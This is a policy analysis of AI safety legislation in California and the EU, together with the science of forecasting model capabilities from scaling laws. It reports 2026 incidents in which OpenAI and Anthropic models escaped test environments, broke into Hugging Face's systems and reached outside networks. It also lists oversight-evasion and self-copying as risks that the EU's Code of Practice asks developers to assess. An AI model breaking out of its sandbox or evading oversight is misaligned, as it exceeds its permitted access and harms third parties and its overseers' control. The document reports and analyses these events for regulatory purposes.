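The audits are the main difference in substance. An outside auditor can discover that a company skipped a test it had promised, whereas nobody outside a Californian developer has a routine way to check. But a company with a vague framework will pass easily if the auditor measures it only against that framework. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, looked at plans for compulsory audits in California and dozens of countries and reported that lawmakers were still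 learning about the pitfalls.

### The first year of SB 53

SB 53's reporting rules faced a serious test in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or they gained access to outside networks, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Yet it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met the law's reporting threshold, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies' voluntary statements.

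The doubt comes from the definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts if it gets around the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An AI agent that escapes from a test and breaks into another company's servers may meet neither condition. Legislators wrote the definition for disasters, but the actual incidents were the kind of warning a regulator would most want to hear about.

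Outsiders do not yet know how many incidents companies reported, because the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 1 January 2027. Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor its models adequately during testing. White (2026), in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, says Bonta's office is monitoring compliance with SB 53 separately from the lawsuit, and mentions no penalty under SB 53. The case suggests that existing law can be used against a careless developer after harm has occurred, whatever the developer disclosed.

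*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, judges SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence. Governments may fix bad rules in place by acting too early or leave people exposed by waiting, so the law trusts companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence while public bodies check it. On this view, light requirements are acceptable at first because they inform heavier ones. But the report also concludes that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, which would show whether trusting the companies was justified.

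### AB 1 and evaluators inside the company

Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1, would amend SB 53. By Zvi's reading, it would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP, which would cover the example model. It would also add recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, to the list of catastrophic risks. The strictest duties would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research. Measuring size by research spending instead of revenue would include a company that trains very capable models but has little to sell yet.

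The bill has four main parts:

- A developer must assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before release.
- Evaluators assigned by the state work inside each large developer.
- Developers report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives are at imminent risk. The wider definition covers loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026.
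- The Office of Emergency Services can issue emergency orders.

The assessment before internal use would cover the period before release, when the Hugging Face break-in happened. The embedded evaluators should also make assessments harder to falsify, because the developer does not choose them and they can see things inside the company that a published report leaves out. They would still depend on the company for computing power and explanations, and the state would have to recruit qualified people while developers pay much more.

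Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that emergency orders could suspend a model's training as well as its use or release. So outside emergencies, AB 1 would govern internal use and release, and a developer could begin a training run without permission. If evaluators found something alarming in a half-trained model, the state could stop the run. Officials would have to take the initiative, but they would have evidence from an actual model, which would not have been available under SB 1047's first version.

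### SB 27 and the speed of research

State Senator Josh Becker's bill, SB 27, would regulate the pace of AI research at the largest companies. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of it in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project. The bill applies to a "very large frontier developer", meaning one that has trained at least one model using more than 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research over the past year. Becker expects five companies to qualify.

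From 1 April 2027, the bill would cap the share of a developer's compute that it may use for frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill would also restrict how the developer may use a model for a set period after the model's parameters last changed. During that period, the developer may train and test the model, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security. The developer may not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve its training methods.

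The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the delay blank. Suppose the delay were three months and a developer finished a model on 1 May. Customers could start using it that day, but the developer's own researchers could not use it to write code for the next model until 1 August. Read literally, the bill would restart the delay after any further fine-tuning.

Each very large developer would also have to publish a monthly "frontier visibility report" containing:

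1. the capabilities of its frontier models;
2. the results of staff surveys, including how much the models speed up employees' work;
3. how it divided its compute between reducing risks, research and serving customers.

The Office of Emergency Services could set its own limits from July 2027. It could also slow progress in other ways or require that a minimum share of compute go to safety. Zvi reads the bill as allowing the office to limit how fast capabilities advance and even to set absolute limits on how far they advance. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* adds that the office would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options.

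### Do the reports decide anything?

SB 27 would tie permission only loosely to disclosure. The cap and the delay would apply from April 2027 regardless of what a developer reported. A company could not earn a larger share for research by showing that its models were harmless, and a report of alarming capabilities would not automatically stop a training run. Lifland and colleagues think that, apart from helping to check compliance, the reports account for only a small part of the bill's effect.

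The Office of Emergency Services provides the stronger link between the monthly reports and permission to train. If the office used its power to limit how far capabilities could advance, it would need a measure of capability, and the reports would be an obvious source. A developer's published results could then help officials decide whether to let it continue. However, they would be judging the company's overall progress rather than whether a particular model was safe to train.

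This makes the reports useful but also gives companies a reason to slant them. An employee who expects that reporting a large speed-up will bring tighter limits may report a small one, and estimates of how much faster someone works are partly guesswork anyway. Developers also choose which capability tests to take seriously. SB 27 handles uncertainty better than SB 1047 did, because a developer doesn't have to predict anything before a training run. The developer can report each month what it has found so far, and the limits apply in the meantime.

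### Its supporters' criticisms

Lifland and colleagues worry most about models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Neither limit covers these models, so a company might use them to automate its research. Lifland and colleagues think algorithms are improving so fast that a new model just under the threshold could outperform the older, larger models that the delay would allow.

The highest efficiency estimate quoted earlier is sixtyfold a year. Even at that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP matches one of only about 4 × 10^25 FLOP from four months before, well short of a 10^26 model. But Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027, and if they are right, past rates are a poor guide to future ones. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

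Another weakness is that the bill measures compute in operations and lets each developer choose how to count them. A company might have 100 new chips, each rated at three units of compute, and 100 old ones, each rated at one. Both kinds might finish a certain research job equally fast because memory speed limits them. The company would report using 300 of its 400 units, or 75%, if it did its research on the new chips, but only 25% if it moved the same work to the old ones. Companies with a wider mix of chips can change the reported share more by moving work this way.

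Independent evaluators would not have to verify the reports until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins. Until then, the regulator would have no power to audit the figures. A company could exceed the cap for those 18 months, and only its own figures would show it. The penalties are civil fines of up to $1 million or an unspecified percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, for each violation and each day. These fines could be severe, but Lifland and colleagues fear they may still be too weak, and they would deter little if nobody could detect a violation.

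They also point out that a start-up could immediately do research with a large developer's newest model without counting towards that developer's cap, and the results might get back to the developer. They doubt that the bill would come soon enough. On a "quite optimistic" view, it might gain the world about a year, which they would use for safety research and negotiating a more lasting slowdown. Even that depends on the legislature passing the bill by April, which would be very fast, and on its blanks being filled with strict numbers.

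### The case against SB 27

The strongest objections concern how much the bill leaves to officials. It would let an emergency-services agency set the speed of a major industry, but it specifies no percentage and no level of capability at which the limits should tighten. Zvi endorses SB 27 but says he would not have done so a year earlier, for fear that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. He changed his mind because he now thinks self-improving AI could be less than a year away, so someone who doubts that forecast has good reason to hold his earlier view.

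Capping the share of compute used for research may also have odd effects. Under a 40% cap, a company with 1,000 units of compute could use 400 for research. If it added 500 units to serve more customers, it could use 600. The bill would favour companies with many users over those that mainly do research, and would reward all of them for building more data centres. An OpenAI employee who writes as Roon, and who supports other parts of the bill, had mixed feelings about it because they feared such fractional caps.

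Zvi expects opponents to call both bills a gift to the leading companies. That charge is weak against SB 27, which limits those companies and leaves smaller rivals alone. A better argument is that a developer in China would be outside California's reach and face no cap, while the risks and benefits of its models would spread beyond China. Becker answers that nobody wins a race by building a system that people cannot control. This is persuasive if the most advanced model is dangerous whoever builds it, but less so if a one-year delay would mainly change who builds it. Congress may settle the matter first, since the draft Great American AI Act would override state laws on model development for three years.

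## The European Union's notification, rebuttal and documentation duties

Unlike California's SB 53, the European Union's AI Act imposes requirements before training. Since 2 August 2025, a developer planning a very large model for the European market has had to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, usually before training begins. The developer may argue at the same time that the model will pose no systemic risk despite its size. If the developer doesn't make that argument, or the Commission rejects it, the developer must test the model, document it, and assess and reduce its risks.

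The Act does not require developers to get permission to train a model or approval to release one. They can start training without waiting for the Commission to reply.

These rules concern general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform many different tasks. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from "high-impact capabilities" and could seriously affect the EU market, public health, safety, security or fundamental rights. Capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities unless its developer shows otherwise.

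The earlier example model, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is above that threshold. Suppose its developer settles the training plan on 1 February 2027, starts pretraining on 1 March and releases the model in Europe on 1 September.

### Notice of a training run

Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that developers should estimate the total compute before pretraining starts, when they allocate chips to the run. If a developer's estimate on 1 February shows that the model will pass the threshold, it must send its notice by 15 February. If training starts on 2 February, the notice could arrive almost two weeks into the run.

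The notice has to state the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the developer calculated it. The estimate should be accurate to within 30%, so the true figure for the example model could be between about 2.5 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer that expects to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP need not notify yet, but a 30% error would take it over the threshold, to 1.17 × 10^25. The developer has to keep tracking its compute and notify the Commission if the total is going to exceed the threshold.

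Under the guidelines, developers must count more than the compute used for pretraining. If a developer generates 100 private training examples with another model and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It can leave out the compute for safety tests, failed experiments and training a "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one (distillation). A distilled model can therefore stay below the 10^25 threshold with abilities it learned from a much larger model.

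The Commission can designate such a model as having systemic risk anyway. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, including the number of parameters, the amount of data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and tools, and how many businesses and people use it. A panel of independent scientists can prompt a designation by sending the Commission an alert. The Commission can also designate a model that a developer failed to report, and fine the developer.

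The notice itself contains nothing about what the model can do, unless the developer chooses to contest the classification.

### Arguing that the model will be ordinary

Article 52 lets the developer submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception. It has two possible lines of argument.

The first is that the model will not match the most advanced models. The developer should include what it knows about the model's "achieved or anticipated capabilities", such as benchmark results or forecasts of those results from scaling analyses. The Commission also strongly advises the developer to describe the architecture, data, training methods, expected tools and anything else that affects capability. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

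The second is that the model poses no systemic risk even though it is among the most capable. This is much harder to show, because the Act defines systemic risk in terms of those same capabilities. The guidelines also rule out the most obvious argument, that safeguards will make the model safe, although a developer can still use its safeguards to meet its later duties.

Suppose the example developer uses the first line of argument. Results from several small models it has trained suggest that the full model will score 60% on a difficult science benchmark where the best existing models score 90%. Other developers passed 10^26 FLOP two years earlier, which also helps its case. The Commission will consider the model's expected scores and how far it exceeds the threshold. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send a draft decision and let the developer respond. Neither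 Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for the decision.

While the Commission considers the objection, the developer has the same duties as if it had not objected. If the Commission accepts the objection, those duties end when it informs the developer. If the model then turns out to be much more capable than forecast, the developer must notify the Commission again, and the Commission can reverse its decision.

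A developer therefore usually has to answer a question about the model's capabilities in its rebuttal before the facts are known. It must submit its arguments with the notification, and in this example the model will not exist for months. The Act allows reassessment on new evidence, after six months at the earliest, but only for models that the Commission designated under Annex XIII. It describes no similar reassessment for a developer whose rebuttal failed when it had only a forecast and who now has test results.

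The procedure resembles the "positive safety determination" in the first version of California's SB 1047, which also offered an early exemption from later duties. The European question is easier to answer because a developer only has to show that its model will be less capable than the most advanced models, not that it will have no dangerous abilities. Benchmarks give some evidence of how a model compares with others. An official decides whether the evidence is good enough, and an honest mistake does little harm because the Commission can correct it later. A developer that doesn't know how capable its model will be can carry on training but remains subject to the duties.

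A model can be well behind the most advanced ones and still be able to help someone make a dangerous virus. The level that counts as high-impact rises as the most advanced models improve, and the Commission states explicitly that it is not fixed. A model that would have been among the most dangerous in 2025 might therefore qualify for an exemption in 2027, even though it would be just as dangerous unless society's defences had improved. The Commission could still designate it under Annex XIII, but that also depends on whether its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

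### The documents and the questions

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that doesn't contest the classification, or contests it and loses, must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. It must also publish a summary of the training data and give other companies the documentation they need to build products on the model. If the model has systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the developer to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from attackers, and evaluate it, including by adversarial testing.

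The law describes these duties in general terms. The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies choose whether to sign it. The Code contains a documentation form, which mostly follows the list in Annex XI of the Act, and a chapter on safety and security. Together with Annex XI, they ask a developer the following questions about capability and closely related matters:

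| Question | Where it comes from | When the developer can answer |
|---|---|---|
| What tasks is the model meant to perform, and in what kinds of system? | Annex XI and the form | Before training, as an intention |
| What kinds of input and output can it handle? | Annex XI and the form | Before training, from the design |
| What did evaluations find, and what were their limitations? | Annex XI | After training |
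| Could it help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? | Safety chapter | Forecast before, test after |
| Could it carry out serious cyberattacks or help with them? | Safety chapter | Forecast before, test after |
| Could it manipulate people on a large scale? | Safety chapter | Forecast before, test after |
| Could people lose control of it, for example because it can evade oversight, copy itself or automate AI research? | Safety chapter | Forecast before, test after |
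| Can it tell when someone is testing it? | Safety chapter | After training, and then only partly |
| When will the developer have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has now? | Safety chapter | Before training, since it is a forecast |
| Why are the remaining risks acceptable, and what would change that? | Safety chapter | Provisionally before, fully after |

The form mainly covers design and intended use, and a developer could complete most of it from its plans. The safety chapter contains nearly all the questions about danger. It lists the capabilities to investigate but doesn't set a pass mark. Each company defines its own risk tiers, decides which level of risk it will accept, and explains its choices to the AI Office.

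If the example developer has signed the Code and sends its notice on 15 February, it must have a safety framework by 15 March. The framework includes the developer's forecast of when it will reach a new risk tier, which may be a range of dates or a probability distribution. It also sets trigger points, such as amounts of compute, at which the developer will run quick tests on the unfinished model. The developer completes the full assessment before release and normally gives the AI Office a report on the model by 1 September.

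The Code also covers training itself, because signatories agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is the closest the European rules come to making training depend on an answer about capability, but the developer makes the judgement and no one else has to confirm it before training continues.

Companies that sign the Code must generally let qualified independent evaluators test a model before release, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find suitable evaluators. The Commission concedes that the market for such evaluators is still developing and that their methods may be inconsistent at first. In supervising signatories, it mainly checks whether they keep to the Code. Companies that don't sign have to show that their own methods are adequate, and can expect more requests for information.

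Another company that trains the example model further after its release takes over the role of provider, with the duties for a systemic-risk model, only if it uses more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the original compute. Few companies would do that much training, because ordinary fine-tuning takes far less compute, even when it removes a model's safeguards.

### Who can change the questions

| Part of the rules | Who can change it | How |
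|---|---|---|
| The 10^25 threshold, Annex XI and Annex XIII | The Commission | A delegated act, which the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block |
| The four duties in Article 55 | The Parliament and the governments | A new law amending the Act |
| The guidelines | The Commission | A revised text, which does not bind the courts |
| The Code of Practice | Its drafters, with the AI Office | A revised code, which the AI Office and a board of member states must find adequate |

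A delegated act lets the Commission adjust technical parts of a law without passing a new one. Article 51 obliges the Commission to adjust the threshold when technological change, such as better algorithms, makes this necessary. The threshold was still 10^25 in the official text of July 2026. If it stays there while dozens of models pass it, the Commission may have to separate the advanced models from the rest by assessing the forecasts in individual rebuttals.

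The specific questions about weapons, hacking and loss of control are in the Code, so they are easier to update than a statute. A company can also avoid them by declining to sign. It would still have to assess systemic risks under Article 55, but it could propose another way of doing so. The Commission can make the Code binding on everyone through a further legal act, and official technical standards are eventually meant to replace the Code.

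### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not penalise a developer that ignored its duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce risks, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or recall it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, far more than the maximum for a violation of SB 53. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

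None of these powers lets the Commission approve or refuse a training run.

The first large test came from the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent the companies formal requests for information, Luca Bertuzzi reported in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the office's first requests to leading developers in October. They covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The answer depends on how good the model is at hacking, so the question is about capability as much as security.

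On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to report an earlier incident in May 2026, in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) says the Act required OpenAI to report it. The Act's definition of an incident therefore seems broader than SB 53's, but a broader definition is of limited use if the regulator learns about an incident from a source other than the developer.

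### Models that are still in testing

The incidents happened during tests, which may be an obstacle to these investigations. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. If that is right, a developer could have few duties while it trains a model and first finds out what it can do.

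The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that developers must assess and reduce a model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Act's text supports this reading well. Article 55 mentions risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its release or use, and the duty to give notice before a model reaches the threshold would make little sense if the Act ignored unreleased models entirely.

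The case against the Commission is also serious. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, points out that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing something on the market. A company becomes a "provider" of a model by putting it on the market, and Gori sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

The two positions are easier to reconcile for a model that later goes on sale in Europe. Its developer clearly becomes a provider, and the Commission can then ask whether it managed the risks properly during training and testing. The Commission's argument is much weaker for a model that a company never intends to release. The company could train it, use it only for research, and argue that it never became a provider.

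The rules on internal use may close part of this gap. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model can count as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not for models with systemic risk. A developer whose European staff rely on an unreleased model every day might therefore be covered. A model that a company uses only in tests, or only outside the EU, is still not covered.

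Bloomberg's sources said the summer's incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so if it fines either company on that basis, the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide who is right.

### Criticism from both sides

Companies have mainly complained that the rules are too heavy and too vague. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and BNP Paribas, asked the EU to delay important parts of the Act by two years. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta refused to sign the Code. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

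The dispute over testing shows that the uncertainty is real. The first steps are harder to call burdensome, since a notice consists of a number and an explanation of how the developer reached it. Testing and documentation take far more work, but companies that train models on this scale already do much of it. Kaplan's second point has some merit for the commitment about continuing development, because the Act has no equally explicit rule. But a company can decline the commitment by not signing, as Meta did.

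Safety groups and some legislators think the Act does too little, or that the Commission uses it too cautiously. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. A Commission spokesperson responded that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, considers the current safeguards "entirely inadequate". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute thinks requests for information are a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act.

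Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, believes the AI Office has sufficient legal powers but lacks staff, expertise and political backing. That is plausible for models on sale in Europe, since the office can already test them and order a recall. More staff would not settle whether the office can act against a model still in training.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that even a recall has limits, because a company can say that it has shut down the model and is now using another. Pandit suggests that regulators specify the safeguards they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem. Such a condition would also apply to how the company tests its next model, and officials could impose it without forecasting that model's abilities.

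## Forecasting a model's capabilities before it is trained

A developer that contests its classification under the EU's AI Act may submit forecasts of its model's benchmark scores, and the Center for AI Policy's bill would have asked applicants for a theory that predicted their model's capabilities. Both provisions depend on developers being able to make such forecasts, which they can to some extent. Companies already forecast large training runs because a failed run wastes millions of dollars. OpenAI published the best-known example in March 2023, when it released GPT-4.

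### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts. The first predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of the training data. OpenAI trained small models by the same method, with up to 10,000 times less compute, and fitted a curve to their losses. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and without using any partial results, OpenAI extended the curve to GPT-4's compute. The company reports that this predicted the final loss "with high accuracy", but it published only a graph, without stating the size of the error.

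The second forecast was of programming skill, measured by how often GPT-4 would solve the short Python problems in a test called HumanEval. OpenAI based it on small models, none of which used more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well the small models did on them, and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training finished. The prediction for the third-easiest group, the only one in the published graph, was very accurate. The other predictions were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

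The forecast had to exclude the hardest problems because small models almost never solve them. If a model fails a problem in all of a thousand attempts, its true success rate might be one in two thousand or one in a billion, and that range is too wide to extrapolate a trend from. But these are the problems on which a larger model is most likely to show an ability that smaller ones lack.

OpenAI also mentions a task on which extrapolation would have failed. Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds instead of its outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on it, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI published no advance forecast for the bar exam, on which GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of candidates and its predecessor around the bottom 10%. It also withheld GPT-4's size and training compute, so outsiders cannot reproduce its forecasts. OpenAI said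 it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before future large runs and hoped other developers would do the same.

### Scaling laws

The curve that OpenAI fitted to its small models' losses is a scaling law:

L(C) = a × C^b + c

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. The constant c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other term shrinks as compute grows, because b is negative.

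Suppose a developer measures compute as a fraction of its planned run, and the true constants are a = 0.2, b = −0.1 and c = 1. Small runs with a ten-thousandth, a thousandth and a hundredth of the planned compute will have losses of 1.50, 1.40 and 1.32. The developer finds the constants that fit these results, sets C to 1 for the planned run, and predicts a loss of 1.20. This kind of forecast can be close even when the formula is wrong. A developer that wrongly left out c and fitted the other constants to the first and last of those runs would still predict about 1.15.

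Another common version, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, uses the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E plays the same role as c, and the other two terms are the loss added by having too small a model and too little data. Both N and D are in the training plan, so a developer that has fitted the constants can estimate the loss before training starts.

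Loss follows smooth curves partly because it is an average over a huge number of tokens. This regularity makes it attractive as a basis for regulation, and a 2026 proposal would use it that way. But an average can hide what a regulator most wants to know. A model might become much better at predicting the few hundred tokens that describe a dangerous laboratory technique, and its average loss over millions of tokens would barely change. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) identifies this averaging as one of two reasons why forecasts based on loss often fail for particular tasks. The other is that no simple formula fits every task, since scores on some rise steadily with scale while others level off or fall.

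### Ten steps in a row

Even where a skill does improve steadily, the score on a task can be hard to forecast. Take a task that needs ten correct steps, and suppose that each step succeeds or fails independently and the model cannot go back and repair a mistake. Its chance of finishing is its reliability per step multiplied by itself ten times:

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all ten |
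|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A developer might forecast that a model will be 92.5% reliable per step, give or take 2.5 points, which would be excellent precision. Over a ten-step task, that gives a success rate between 35% and 60%. Over fifty steps, the range is 0.5% to 8%, so the highest estimate is about fifteen times the lowest. A model that can notice and fix its mistakes will do better, but the developer then has to forecast how well it does that too.

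The logarithm of the success rate is much easier to forecast, because taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, which is probably one reason the forecast worked.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The table also illustrates a long dispute. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) quotes the definition that started it, from a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it, large ones have it, and nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small ones. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the examples of multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks, where models score no better than chance up to a certain scale and then their scores rise steeply.

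In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer of Stanford and his coauthors argued that the jumps might come from how the tests are scored. Suppose that reliability per step rises evenly from 50% to 95% over a series of increasingly large models. A test that gives credit only for the complete answer will show almost nothing for the first half of the series and then a surge, while a test that gives credit for each correct step will show the same models improving steadily.

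*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) describes another way that multiple-choice tests hide progress. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.30 will choose it if the three wrong options have 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, but not if one of them has 0.35. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities the model will give to the wrong options as well as to the right one.

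However, better scoring does not remove every jump. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites later studies in which carefully chosen metrics reduced the irregularity without eliminating it. Other researchers have found tasks on which models do no better than chance until their pretraining loss falls below a certain level, which looks like a real break in the trend.

The mirage argument is convincing for many of the original examples, but it is less reassuring than it sounds because users need the whole answer to be right. If a model's success rate per step rises from 70% to 95%, its success rate on the ten-step task rises from 3% to 60%. That is a sudden change for users, even if the per-step rate improved smoothly. The argument shows only that a developer could have predicted the change if it knew the ten steps and could test small models on each one. This is feasible for a programming problem,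 but making a virus involves steps that nobody has fully listed, and some of them take place in a laboratory, where no program can grade the result.

### How well do benchmark forecasts work?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. It found a smooth relation between pretraining loss and task score for only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, fluctuated too much to show a pattern, or followed no trend. Small changes in the set-up also affected the trends. Scores on one common-sense quiz followed an irregular trend in one set of experiments and a regular one in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

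Five months later, researchers at Apple came to a much more optimistic conclusion. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped loss altogether and predicted scores directly from compute. If Q is the share of correct answers, corrected for guessing, their formula is:

−log(Q) = A / C^α

The researchers ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and twelve well-known benchmarks. After fitting the formula to the smaller runs, they predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On one coding benchmark the error was only 1.5 points, but this was 13% of the score because the models still scored low.

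The two results are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues kept the data and training method fixed, chose popular benchmarks, excluded from the fit any run that scored less than five points above chance, and extrapolated a short distance. Lourie and colleagues took whatever tasks the earlier researchers had used, including many on which small models had little or no ability. A dangerous capability that no existing model has is more like those tasks than like GSM8K.

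How far ahead a developer can forecast also depends on the size of its test runs. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tried to predict how often a 12-billion-parameter model would solve mathematics problems, using models from the same family trained with less compute. Their forecasts were reliable only if the largest of these models had used at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. Above that threshold, the error in the logarithm of the pass rate settled at around 10%, which for a true pass rate of 50% means a forecast between 47% and 54%.

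A test run with a hundredth of the example model's 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would cost about $250,000 at the 2024 prices quoted earlier, against $25 million for the full run. Forecasting over Apple's shorter distance would require a test run costing nearly $4 million. A developer that can pay for the full run could afford either, so a regulator could reasonably require a test run. But the example model takes over 1,600 times as much compute as the model in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, and nobody has shown publicly that the same limits hold at the larger scale.

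Better methods are reducing the errors. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trains a small network to predict scores from the full pattern of token losses and the scores so far. Across 66 tasks, the network's error was 44% lower than a standard formula's. *Small-Scale Experiments* also reports that models trained on the same data have matching capabilities when their pretraining loss is the same, even if their size and design differ. That condition is hard to meet because developers change their data with nearly every new model.

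Researchers have also used AI systems to make these forecasts, with poor results so far. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 predicted scores from descriptions of experiments. It was off by about 15 points on average, though it was better at predicting which of two results would be higher. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether newer models could predict the rest of a single run's results from the first part. Overall, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did no better than a rule that repeats the last score. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol more information about the run increased its error by 27%.

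### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Most of these studies forecast what a model can do at the end of pretraining. That was reasonable for GPT-4, because OpenAI found that it did equally well on multiple-choice exams, on average, before and after post-training. Since then, developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1.

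Khatri's team spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, meaning hours of work by one AI chip, looking for a scaling law for this stage. The curve they settled on is S-shaped:

score = R + (A − R) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R is the starting score, A is the ceiling the score approaches, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets the curve's steepness. If R is 20%, A is 60%, M is 10,000 GPU-hours and B is 1, the model reaches 40% after 10,000 hours, 50% after 30,000 and 56% after 90,000. The researchers fitted such a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a long run on mathematics problems, and it closely predicted the scores over the next 50,000.

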